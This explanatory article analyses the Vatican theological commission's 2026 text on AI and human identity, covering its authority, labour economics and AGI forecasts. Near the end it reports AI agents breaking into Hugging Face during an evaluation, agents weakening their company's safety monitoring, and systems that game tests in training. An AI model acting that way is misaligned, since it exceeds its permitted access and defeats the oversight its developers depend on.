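# The Vatican document "Quo vadis, humanitas?" on AI and the future of humanity

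## What is "Quo vadis, humanitas?" and what authority does it have?

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* (Latin for "Humanity, where are you going?") is a Catholic study by the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office. It examines how artificial intelligence (AI), digital culture and biotechnology change the way people understand themselves. Its subject is Christian anthropology, the theological account of what a human being is. The Vatican published it on 4 March 2026 with the approval of Pope Leo XIV.

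"Quo vadis, humanitas?" argues against two movements, transhumanism and posthumanism, in 164 numbered paragraphs. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Posthumanists deny that the human being has a fixed form or a privileged place among animals and machines. The commission responds that human life is a vocation, the answer each person gives to a call from God, and that everyone has an "infinite dignity" that no ability, act or condition can reduce. The document doesn't set rules for AI companies or propose a law.

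The Italian original, *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), fills 48 pages of the Vatican press office's bulletin and has 200 notes. Mares (2026), in *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*, reported for the Catholic agency OSV News that the document was available in Italian and Spanish on the day of release. The first English news reports therefore relied on unofficial translations. The Vatican's website now also has English, French and Portuguese versions, and the quotations in those early reports differ from the official English wording. One sentence that Mares quotes, about bioengineering laboratories, has no counterpart in the official English.

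The official English translation contains mistakes. In paragraph 22 (cited as "n. 22" by Catholic writers), the theologians warn in Italian that dreams of remaking humanity through technology end up compromising our common humanity and the bonds between people. The English translator wrote "comprises" instead of "compromises", which loses the warning. Where the English is puzzling, it is best to check the Italian.

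### A commission of theologians

Pope Paul VI founded the commission on 11 April 1969, according to *International Theological Commission*, its official profile from the Holy See (the pope and his offices, which form the central government of the Catholic Church). In 1967 the first Synod, an assembly of bishops from around the world, had asked for a team of scholars to work beside the doctrinal office. Lorda (2023), in *Twentieth Century Theology*, quotes Paul VI telling the cardinals on 28 April 1969 that he had taken up the request, along with other changes to that office after the Second Vatican Council, the 1962–1965 meeting of the world's Catholic bishops in Rome. The pope, as quoted by Marrero Moreno, wanted distinguished researchers, loyal to the Church's teaching, who would both deepen and protect the faith. Lorda credits the commission with helping to calm Catholic theology in the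 years that followed.

John Paul II gave the International Theological Commission permanent statutes in *Tredecim anni* (1982). The pope appoints its members, normally no more than thirty, for renewable five-year terms, and they must come from different countries and schools of theology. The head of the doctrinal office presides. He or the pope sets the questions for study, though bishops' conferences and other Vatican departments may propose them. The commission's website lists about thirty earlier documents, including studies of human development (1976), the human person as the image of God (2004) and natural law (2009).

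None of these texts belongs to the magisterium, the official teaching of the pope and the bishops. The International Theological Commission's own 1975 document, *The Ecclesiastical Magisterium and Theology*, defines the magisterium as a teaching task that belongs to bishops in communion with the pope, and distinguishes it from the task of theologians, who investigate and explain doctrine. According to the encyclopedia entry *International Theological Commission*, the commission has a consultative but not a deliberative voice in the Church's ordinary teaching.

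Texts by the commission, such as *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, rank below three other kinds of Church document, even when a pope has approved them. A constitution of an ecumenical council has the authority of the world's bishops acting together with the pope. An encyclical is a letter by which a pope teaches the whole Church in his own name, as Leo XIV later did in *Magnifica humanitas*, and Pius XII insisted in 1950 that such letters call for assent. Next come the declarations and notes of the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, described that office's task as helping the pope and the bishops to proclaim the Gospel. Its documents share in the pope's ordinary teaching when he expressly approves them. One is *Antiqua et nova*, a 2025 note on AI that *Quo vadis, humanitas?*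 cites in seven of its 200 notes.

### The drafting, and what the pope approved

A sub-commission of nine theologians wrote the text. Javier Prades López, a Spanish priest, chaired it, and the other members were Alberto Cozzi, Simon Francis Gaine, Carlos Maria Galli, Reinhard Huetter, Victor Ronald La Barrera Villarreal, Isabell Naumann, Josée Ngalula and Bernard Pottier. They and the full International Theological Commission discussed the subject from 2022 to 2025. The statutes allow a sub-commission to consult outside experts, including non-Catholics, but the document's preliminary note names none. The members are specialists in what the Church believes about the soul, but with no outside experts named, readers have to judge the claims about how AI systems work, or what they do to their users, by the evidence behind them.

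The commission's members approved the text unanimously at their 2025 plenary session. Leo XIV received them in Rome during the session, on 26 November, and encouraged them to study the "new things" shaping the world, according to Catholic Connect's *Pope Leo XIV Calls on Theologians to Bridge Faith And Science* (2025). The text then went to Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who presides over the commission as head of the doctrinal office. According to the preliminary note, he obtained the pope's approval and authorised publication on 9 February 2026. The note gives that date only for the authorisation, but Piro's Vatican News report, *The International Theological Commission (ITC): Humanity's future lies in relationship, not technology*, gives it as the date of the pope's approval.

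In that note, the commission reports that it approved the text *in forma specifica*, "in specific form". The phrase describes the members' vote here, but it could mislead readers who know Vatican documents, because a pope who approves a department's act in that form makes it his own. The commission records the vote because, under the 1982 statutes, if the members approve a text only in general terms, its authors may publish it as their personal work and the commission takes no responsibility for it. With a vote in specific form, the members stand behind this text as a body.

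Under rules set by John Paul II, the commission must submit its conclusions to the pope, and it may publish a document approved by a majority of its members if the Holy See has no difficulty with it. Leo XIV's approval therefore suggests that he saw no obstacle to publication and probably thought the text useful. It does not make him the document's author or turn its arguments into papal teaching. A Catholic philosopher who thinks the commission has misread the posthumanists can say so in print without dissenting from Church teaching. The description above the National Catholic Register's *International Theological Commission*, "New Vatican-approved document", is accurate, but readers can easily take it to imply more authority than the procedure gives the text.

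Much of "Quo vadis, humanitas?" quotes councils, popes and the doctrinal office, and these quotations keep the authority of their sources. When it repeats the Second Vatican Council's teaching that human beings find themselves only by giving themselves to others (n. 120), Catholics owe that teaching the respect due to a council. But the statement that AGI, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, is "still far off" (n. 41) is the theologians' own judgement. Readers therefore have to check the notes to know how much weight a given sentence has.

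### Why the text marks sixty years of Gaudium et spes

The commission tied *Quo vadis, humanitas?* to the anniversary of *Gaudium et spes* ("Joy and hope"), the constitution on the Church in the modern world that the bishops and Paul VI issued on 7 December 1965, at the end of the Second Vatican Council. The constitution is called "pastoral" because the bishops wanted to speak to the actual circumstances of people's lives, and they addressed everyone, not only Catholics. The commission explains its choice in n. 7, arguing that *Gaudium et spes* was the first document of such rank to set out systematically a vision of the human being in the light of Christ.

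The theologians take a method and a question from that constitution. The bishops of 1965 had adopted John XXIII's call to read the "signs of the times", which meant looking at what was happening in the world and asking what it meant for faith. The commission calls its version discernment, which it describes as sorting what is compatible with the Gospel from what is not, while expecting to learn from both (n. 6). The bishops had also asked what all the "feverish activity" of 1960s technology was for and where it was leading. The theologians use the title of the 2026 text to ask the same question of people who can now edit genes and talk to machines.

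The document also draws its central ideas from *Gaudium et spes*. These include "integral vocation", the phrase around which the commission builds its positive case, and the claim that the mystery of the human being becomes clear only in Christ (n. 148), on which the fourth chapter depends. A non-Christian reader can follow much of the cultural criticism in the first half without accepting that claim, but most of the argument in the second half relies on it.

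### Popes on technology before Leo XIV

Before assessing any technology, the commission summarizes what earlier popes taught about the subject (nn. 25-29). Most of this belongs to the Church's social doctrine, the teaching on work, property, the state and the common good that popes have developed since Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical *Rerum novarum*. In 1967, Paul VI welcomed technical progress as necessary for growth but held that economics and technology mean nothing unless they serve people. The commission takes from him the standard it uses throughout, "integral" development, which means the good of each person and of the whole person. In 1979, John Paul II observed that humanity seemed under threat from its own products, and asked whether progress was making life on earth "more human" in every respect. In 2009, Benedict XVI described technical work as a response to a calling from God, but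 warned that engineers and their customers ask "how" so often that they forget to ask "why", and then begin to imagine that human beings can re-create themselves. Francis admired the beauty of an aircraft and a skyscraper in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, but he also gave the popes' worry about technology its best-known name, the "technocratic paradigm". He meant a habit of mind in which people treat the world as formless material to possess, master and transform, and then treat society and one another the same way.

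The four objected to technical capacity that sets its own goals, not to technology as such, and the commission adopts that objection with little change. Its argument in nn. 31-33 is more distinctive. There it rejects the view that technology is a neutral tool with good and bad uses, arguing that people come to organise their lives around what a tool makes possible. Motorways and fast trains, for example, changed where families live and work. Digital technology goes further because people think and communicate with it, so the commission treats it as an environment in which people live.

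### Four chapters, and how little of them concerns AI

Each of the four chapters has a key word, which the commission explains in nn. 8-12.

| Part | Paragraphs | Key word | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1-20 | | Method, aims, definitions of transhumanism and posthumanism |
| Chapter I | 21-62 | Development | Papal teaching, effects of technology, criticism of the two movements |
| Chapter II | 63-105 | Vocation | Time, place, family and people; life as a call |
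| Chapter III | 106-127 | Identity | The self as a gift and a task; the body; the human place in the cosmos |
| Chapter IV | 128-158 | The dramatic condition | Tensions of human life, sin, salvation in Christ |
| Conclusion | 159-164 | | Divinisation (sharing in God's life by grace), Mary, the poor |

The key words "development", "vocation" and "identity" form an argument. Any idea of development presupposes some idea of what would count as an improvement, and so of what human beings are for (n. 22). The commission answers that they are for a relationship to which God calls them, which is their vocation. In answering that call, people work out their identity. The commission notes that its earlier documents never examined identity explicitly, and says it does so now because technology seems to permit interventions in human nature that were unthinkable until recently (n. 11).

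The commission uses "dramatic" to mean that a human life unfolds like a drama, through free choices in particular circumstances, with the possibility of failure and suffering, and that nobody completes it within history (nn. 12 and 129). On this view, no one can deduce a person's identity in advance or manufacture it. That gives the commission a reason to distrust any technical or political programme that promises to settle who a person is.

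AI is the main subject of only seven of the document's 164 paragraphs (nn. 36-41 and 46), about 4 per cent, with passing mentions elsewhere. These seven fall within nn. 35-46, which also cover the flood of online data, mass media, the hunger for recognition on social networks, the dangers of the internet for children, and political polarisation. Transhumanism and posthumanism get much more space and recur in every chapter.

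News coverage gave a different impression. Mares reported that the commission had devoted "considerable attention" to AI, under a headline about "a world governed by machines". The phrase in the headline comes from n. 49, a paragraph on digital religion, where the theologians worry about believers who look to technology for access to God.

The commission's few paragraphs on AI describe the technology as it was in 2025, five months before publication. The notes give 19 August 2025 as the access date for web pages, and the latest papal text they cite is from 4 October 2025.

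## Why does Pope Leo XIV call AI another industrial revolution?

Leo XIV made the comparison on 10 May 2025, two days after his election, when he explained his choice of name to the cardinals. He chose it mainly because Leo XIII had written the encyclical *Rerum novarum* ("Of new things") during the first great industrial revolution (Leo XIV, 2025). He said the Church was now offering its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI, which brought new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". The International Theological Commission quotes this explanation near the start of *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (n. 4).

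The new pope was invoking the precedent of his namesake Leo XIII, who in 1891 considered factories, slums and strikes and set out what workers, owners and governments owed one another. The comparison's implications for AI depend on what Leo XIII taught about those obligations.

### What Leo XIII taught in 1891

In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII described an economy in which industry and science had advanced quickly while a few people held enormous fortunes and most workers lived in misery. He blamed greed and the loss of the craft guilds. Governments had abolished the guilds in the previous century and put nothing in their place, so each worker faced the employer alone. A few very rich men, he wrote, had been able to lay on the poor a yoke "little better than that of slavery itself".

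Socialists proposed to end this by abolishing private property, and Leo XIII spent much of the letter arguing against them. He argued that abolition would hurt workers, because a worker who saves and buys a plot of land owns "only his wages under another form", so a state that takes the land takes the wages too. He also held, following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, that owners should give away what they don't need for a decent life, though as a duty of charity that the law can't enforce except in extreme cases. He wanted the law to help as many workers as possible to become owners, which he expected to narrow the gulf between the two classes.

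Leo XIII rejected the employers' view that any wage is fair if both sides agreed to it. He argued that labour is personal, because a man's strength belongs to him, and that if it were only personal, he could sell it for as little as he liked. But labour is also necessary, because a man must work to stay alive. The poor have no other way to get what they need, so they can't bargain freely. Justice therefore requires every contract to pay at least enough to support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", and a worker who accepts less because he fears something worse is a victim of injustice.

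Leo XIII gave the state a real but limited role in protecting workers. He held that rulers must act when a class suffers harm that nobody else can prevent, and that the poor have a stronger claim on them because the rich can protect themselves. He wanted limits on working hours, shorter shifts for miners, and no children in factories before their bodies and minds had developed. But he thought the law should go no further than remedying the harm requires. He preferred to have workers' associations or special boards, rather than officials, settle wages and hours.

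He considered unions the most important of those associations. He argued that people have a natural right to form them, and that a government that bans them attacks the same impulse that leads people to form states. But he suspected that secret leaders ran many existing unions, and he urged Catholics to found their own. He also rejected the idea that owners and workers are natural enemies, arguing that "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital".

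### From labour to human identity

In making the comparison, Leo XIV adopts Leo XIII's attitude more than his policies. Like Leo XIII, he treats a change in machinery as a question of justice and assumes that the Church can contribute to an argument among employers, workers and governments. Two months after the address to the cardinals, he sent a message to the AI for Good Summit, a United Nations conference in Geneva. The International Theological Commission quotes the message at length in n. 31. Leo wrote that humanity was "at a crossroads" and listed seven areas that AI was transforming: education, work, art, healthcare, governance, the military and communication.

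Labour was one of three things described as at stake in May, but by July it was one item in a list of seven. The passage ends with the many people whom the new technology had led to ask what it means to be human, which is the question the commission pursues. The commission uses the message to support its argument that sorting good applications from bad ones isn't enough, and it doesn't return to labour.

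### The document on profit, pollution and the poor

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* never names *Rerum novarum*, the 1891 letter, although it quotes Leo XIV explaining that he took his name because of it. It does not discuss unemployment, wages or working hours. It mentions in passing that AI affects people at work (n. 37) and that there is more to life than finding a job to earn a living (n. 106). The omission is understandable in a text about what a human being is, but most readers would expect a comparison between AI and the industrial revolution to include what the letter said about labor.

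On economics, the commission is interested in who benefits from technology and who is harmed by it. It answers most fully when discussing the natural environment (n. 34). It argues that people are now surrounded by artificial things, such as plastic, steel, concrete and genetically modified crops, and no longer see nature as a guide to how they should act. Those who seek the greatest possible profit then treat nature as something to correct so that it yields more. Farmers clear forests for intensive cultivation and exhaust the soil, and mining companies pollute whole regions to extract materials for electronic devices. The commission adopts Francis's term "ecological debt" for what the rich North owes the poor South, and adds in a note that "North" and "South" are social and economic categories that don't strictly follow geography.

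That paragraph gives no figures, and most of its examples are older than AI. In a note, the theologians cite Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, a 2021 book about the minerals, energy and labour behind AI systems, but they don't mention the electricity and water that data centres consume in the text itself. They say that the search for profit damages land in poor countries, without saying how much of the damage comes from digital technology.

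The commission discusses markets only briefly. It warns that the "anonymous laws of the market and profit" often harm the people whom technology was meant to help (n. 22), and that powerful interests in a global economy spread one mass-produced culture at the expense of weaker ones (n. 71). It wants banks and other financial institutions to attend to the real economy and to the most fragile societies (n. 95). It complains that the dream of a technologically perfected humanity draws money and energy away from the urgent problems of people suffering now (n. 63).

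"Quo vadis, humanitas?" ends with the poor (n. 164), warning that technological development favours "those who already have much power" and that the weakest risk becoming waste material or "collateral damage" because they are of no use to the powerful. This is the closest the document comes to discussing unemployment. The danger differs from the one Leo XIII described in 1891, when factory workers suffered because employers needed their labour and could get it cheaply.

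### Work and unemployment in the encyclical

Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, supplied most of what the commission had left out. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, and the Vatican presented it ten days later, according to Omnes, in *«Magnifica humanitas». Full text of the first encyclical of Leo XIV* (2026). The encyclical's fourth chapter has a long section on work.

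In the Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), the pope begins with the purpose of work. He describes work as a normal path to maturity, through which people support their families, use their abilities and build together what none of them could achieve alone (nn. 148-149). Because income is only part of that purpose, he accepts payments to the poor in emergencies but not as the only response. The goal is for each person to live with dignity from his or her own work, which is a reason to doubt the proposal, popular among some technologists, to let machines do the work and pay everyone an income.

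Leo is sceptical of the promise that AI will improve jobs. It may take over dull tasks, but it also often makes workers keep pace with the machine, exposes them to automated surveillance and leaves them less skilled (n. 150). Critics of factory work in the 1890s had similar complaints.

Leo XIV writes that in some places there is a "legitimate fear" that the number of jobs will shrink fast, affecting families and whole local economies (n. 151). He says many sectors already combine very high pay for a few specialists with falling wages for a large part of the workforce. He accepts that technology should relieve people of dangerous and repetitive tasks, but he holds that protecting employment should be the general rule and that higher profits can't justify systematically sacrificing jobs (n. 152). His main, non-economic reason is that a rich society that employed only a small fraction of its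 people would condemn the rest to "forced inactivity" and decline as a human community while it advanced technically (n. 154).

Leo XIV expects automation to proceed differently across countries. Wealthy countries automate quickly and chaotically and need fewer workers, while much of the world remains stuck with underpaid labour and partly adopted machines (n. 153). He asks for action before jobs disappear, and proposes that employers who introduce AI also take "verifiable measures" to protect employment, retrain staff and give them a say (n. 156). He also wants governments to make retraining available to all, so that the burden of adapting doesn't fall entirely on workers, and companies to count job quality among their measures of success. He sets no thresholds and doesn't say who would verify the employers' measures.

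He also discusses the people already working behind the technology (n. 173). Millions of people, many of them young women, label data, train models and screen disturbing material for very low pay. In some regions, children crush rock to extract the rare earth elements used in devices. The parallel with 1891 is almost exact here, since Leo XIII had asked for shorter shifts in the mines and for children to be kept out of workshops.

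Catholic reviewers disagree about how much of this is new. The Acton Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, describes the economic paragraphs largely as a restatement of earlier popes on the dignity of the worker, the harm of unemployment and the value of trade unions. Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a review of the encyclical, criticises Leo for this, saying that he retreats into "the categories of 1891 and 1981" (1981 is the year of John Paul II's encyclical on work). The criticism is fair to the remedies in n. 156, which assume that employers will still want people if governments train them well enough. It is less fair to nn. 154-155, where the pope writes that unions, cooperatives and welfare organisations are no longer sufficient by themselves, and that where work is shrinking, societies must rethink how work is connected to citizenship.

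### What the American figures show in 2026

Most available figures come from the United States, and the one that best fits the pope's fear concerns office work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and its partner RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept to its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The cause is slower hiring, not layoffs, so the people affected are mostly job seekers who were not hired.

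The estimate compares the real economy with an imaginary one in which hiring continued on its pre-2020 trend. By subtraction, that trend now stands about 800,000 jobs above the level of April 2023, so more than half of the missing jobs never existed. A different starting year would give a different trend. The timing also makes it hard to blame AI for the whole gap. By April 2023, ChatGPT had been out for only five months and few firms had reorganised around it, but the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for more than a year. Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic recovery. The researchers name AI only as a possible cause.

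Another Burning Glass Institute report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, makes the suspicion more plausible. According to its summary, AI is narrowing entry into office careers while opening new routes between jobs "for those who can reach them". If that's right, the harm falls mainly on the young, as Leo XIV feared when he called job insecurity "particularly devastating" for them (n. 167).

If AI were replacing labour across the economy, output per hour of work should also rise unusually fast, and employees should receive a smaller share of national income. Leo XIV warns of the second change when he writes that income from capital "risks replacing income from labor" (n. 160). Neither change alone would show that AI was the cause, because new factories and better management also raise output per hour, and workers' share of income can shrink when their bargaining position weakens. An average for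 the whole economy could also hide a large gain in a few occupations.

### What economists dispute

Economists disagree about whether AI has much to do with the hiring slowdown and whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones. The headlines collected on the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page are mixed. On 4 September 2026, *The Economist* announced that "an AI jobs boom is here". Two days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported one of the best job markets in years for Americans without college degrees, and in October *Business Insider* described white-collar business as thriving "even as jobs dry up". These reports can all be true, because building data centres creates work for electricians and builders before AI replaces any clerks.

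Even the more optimistic forecasts involve considerable disruption. In *Workforce in motion*, a study for the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation will replace. They also estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to find a different kind of job, with a range of six to sixteen million depending on how quickly employers adopt the technology. Only about one in seven could make the move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential. More than 70 per cent of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid two fifths of the workforce, mainly in office support, shops and transport. These projections come from a firm that advises companies on such changes, and the wide range suggests how much they depend on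 assumptions.

Official statistics may be slow to show how AI affects jobs. Surveys sort people into occupations defined years ago, and Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that such data can miss work that emerges from new technologies. This could make the effect on employment look worse than it is, because the surveys have categories for the jobs that disappear but may not have them for the new ones.

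### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The likeness to industrialisation is strongest in the complaint about who gains. Leo XIII wrote of a few enormous fortunes, and Leo XIV writes of wealth in ever fewer hands (n. 161). In both periods, the institutions meant to protect workers belonged to an earlier economy. Leo XIII complained that the guilds had gone and nothing had replaced them, and Leo XIV makes a similar complaint about unions that grew up around the factory. A slow start would not count heavily against the comparison, because steam power took decades to spread through British industry. The economic historian Robert Allen describes a long period in the early nineteenth century, which he calls "Engels' pause", when wages in Britain barely rose although output per worker did.

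But the two revolutions affect different people. Factories took on workers, including women and children, and the scandal of 1891 was the terms of their employment. In the American figures for 2026, the problem is that employers are not hiring office workers, while people without degrees are finding jobs. Ramírez and colleagues note that AI affects cognitive work that once seemed resistant to automation. After earlier waves of mechanisation, displaced workers or their children could move into offices and classrooms. If AI can do much of that work too, history offers less support than it seems to for the old reassurance that people will find other work.

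The comparison is weakest where Leo XIII assumes that the economy needs workers. He argued that capital can't do without labour, and thought it obvious that "it is only by the labor of working men that States grow rich". Much of his teaching depends on this. Workers deserve a share of a country's wealth because they produce it. A union has power because the owner needs its members, and a minimum wage helps workers only if employers want to hire them. If AI systems came to do most work more cheaply than people, these arguments would lose much of their force, though rulers would still have a duty to protect the poor.

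No figure from 2026 shows that capital has reached that point, and the 4.4 million jobs added outside white-collar work suggest that it is some way off. If it came closer, the most useful part of *Rerum novarum* might be its advice that the law should turn as many workers as possible into owners. People who owned a share of the machines would have an income even if no one hired them. In the chapter on work in his own encyclical, Leo XIV asks for fairer taxes, social protection and industrial policy to correct the concentration of wealth (nn. 162-164), but he doesn't take up Leo XIII's proposal to spread ownership.

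## What does the document say AI is, and is it right?

Whether machines could one day do most human work depends on what AI is and how far it can develop. The International Theological Commission discusses both in paragraphs 32-41, starting from its view that tools shape their users and that digital technology is an environment as well as a tool. It counts AI and social media among the "intellectual technologies", which aim to enhance what people think and how they think (n. 32).

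"Quo vadis, humanitas?" suggests that digital technology is even changing what people mean by "universal" (n. 33). The word used to refer to a nature all human beings have in common, and now refers more to what they share through a global network.

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" introduces AI as a way of coping with too much information (n. 36), after describing internet users who feel like "insignificant dots" in a flow of data that nobody can govern (n. 35). It describes an AI system as organising such data statistically, finding correlations and proposing decisions based on inferences beyond human calculation. Individuals can't always control the algorithms, and sometimes companies and governments can't either.

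"Quo vadis, humanitas?" then distinguishes two kinds of AI. AI "in the narrow sense" quickly analyses large amounts of data and calculates probabilities (n. 37). The document includes in this category systems that generate their own training data and refine their own internal processes. It describes the second kind, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a future technology "capable of replacing all computational and operational aspects of human intelligence" (n. 38).

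The first definition suits a program that scores loan applications. It is less helpful for the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models do calculate probabilities, because developers train them to predict the next piece of a text, but a reader who knew only that wouldn't guess what the calculations can achieve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Unlike a correlation, a proof consists of steps that follow from earlier ones. OpenAI supplied a version that a proof-checking program can verify, so people can inspect the reasoning even though no human found it.

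The split into narrow AI and AGI also leaves out the most widely used systems. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican document the commission cites for this distinction, describes narrow systems as designed for limited functions such as translating languages, classifying images or answering questions (n. 8). A single chatbot now does all three and writes software, but it can't do everything a person can.

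### AGI and quantum processors

The commission expects AGI to come from "extremely high computing speeds, made possible by the future development of quantum processors" (n. 38). There is no good reason to believe this. Known methods would let quantum computers solve a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules, far faster than ordinary computers. But training a neural network mostly means multiplying very large tables of numbers, and nobody has shown that a quantum computer would speed this up as much. The systems that prove theorems and write software in 2026 run on conventional chips.

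Speed is a poor explanation of general intelligence. A computer chip switches billions of times a second, while a nerve cell fires at most several hundred times, yet for decades computers could not hold a conversation.

The theologians give no source for the claim. Just before making it, they cite paragraphs of the Vatican note that attribute recent progress to neural networks, other machine-learning methods and "specialized processors", but don't mention quantum processors. The error matters because people who think AGI requires a technology that is still experimental will tend to think AGI is far off.

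### Who sets an AI system's goals?

The official English version of "Quo vadis, humanitas?" says that "the development objectives are managed independently by the system" (n. 36). Readers will probably take this to mean that AI systems choose their own goals.

The Italian text, which the Vatican (2026) published in its press bulletin, is vaguer: "Le finalità dello sviluppo vengono gestite in proprio dal sistema." *Finalità* are ends or purposes, and *sviluppo* ("development") is the key word of the chapter, where it usually refers to the progress of societies. *Sistema* could be software or the technological system as a whole. The sentence may therefore be about societies that let technology determine their direction, which would bring it close to Francis's criticism of the technocratic paradigm.

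If the sentence is about software, it conflicts with the 2025 Vatican note, a text of higher rank. According to the note, AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", even when they reach them by paths that nobody can reconstruct (n. 45). The note's description is closer to how companies build these systems, because developers decide what the training rewards and users state the task.

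But neither of these steps settles everything the system will do. An agent (an AI system that carries out long, multi-step tasks) sets intermediate goals for itself. Training can also instil unwanted habits, because a system that games the test may score as well as one that does the work properly. The note allows for some of this when it warns that human control "may effectively diminish" as models learn more independently. So the English text of n. 36 is wrong about the goals people give AI systems, but partly right about the goals that emerge during training or a task.

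### Is AGI "still far off"?

The commission says AGI is "still far off" but that companies are pursuing it with great determination and sometimes without enough caution (n. 41). Little of its argument depends on the timing, since it says its questions arise whether AGI is "a distant dream or an imminent innovation". Still, "far off" is a factual claim, and the commission last consulted its web sources in August 2025.

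Most experts would have agreed with them then. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) published the first results of a large forecasting survey that November, and the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. This doesn't prove the forecasters wrong, but few of them can have expected it so soon.

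AI agents now also do part of the laboratories' own research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, about 46 per cent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that delivers models to users.

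The boldest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group known for a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. On that basis, all the group's forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before METR's estimate, the group's most bullish member had given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. The group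 published quickly and admits that its modelling may contain errors. An AI that could do AI research better than anyone might also still be unable to do some other jobs.

A larger and more cautious group gave much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, expected it in 2047.

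The institute's definition of AGI is also much easier to test than the commission's. The system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. Observers could check each of these conditions. To apply the commission's definition, they would first have to agree which aspects of intelligence are "computational and operational", which philosophers dispute.

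The institute ran its survey in April and May 2026, before the proofs of the autumn, and AI had nearly reached one of the experts' shorter-term forecasts before the survey closed. The survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answer was three hours and 24 minutes. On 8 May, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

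This fits a pattern that Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd has a stake in the result because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

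"Still far off" was a reasonable claim in 2025, but by December 2026 it was openly disputed. No system had met the institute's definition, and OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that take a researcher a few hours. Progress may also be slower outside software and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so provide endless practice, because work such as a diplomat's can't be checked that way. But the theologians' confidence that there is plenty of time is less well supported than when they wrote.

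### Could AGI escape human control?

The commission warns that AGI could have "profound consequences that risk escaping human control" where people have "consciously weakened or abandoned" specific aspects of their own intelligence (n. 38). In the Italian, the consequences may escape the control "of human reason". The theologians are thinking of a society that gives up judging for itself. They describe a vicious circle in which people ask AI to manage the problems that AI has caused, until they can no longer turn back. They add that some writers present this as destiny, like a natural process. They also worry about the speed of a "hyperconnected" world, in which economic, political and military events accelerate until no one can govern them (n. 39).

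Many AI safety researchers have a different fear, that a system will pursue the wrong goal while competent people are trying to stop it. The commission mentions machines dominating the planet only when it describes fears in films and novels (n. 52). The Vatican's 2025 note takes the possibility more seriously. It reports that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in autonomous weapons and accepts that this danger "demands serious attention" (n. 101), but it treats misuse by people with bad intentions as more pressing (n. 102).

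The commission's condition for losing control is too narrow, because events in 2026 showed that control can fail without AGI and without anyone giving up on human reason. An independent investigation by METR found that, in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, according to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

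The vicious circle that "Quo vadis, humanitas?" describes fits the AI laboratories rather well. They use AI to build better AI and to monitor training, and if METR's estimate is right, much of their recent acceleration comes from doing so. As this process speeds up, people have less time to understand each system before it helps build the next.

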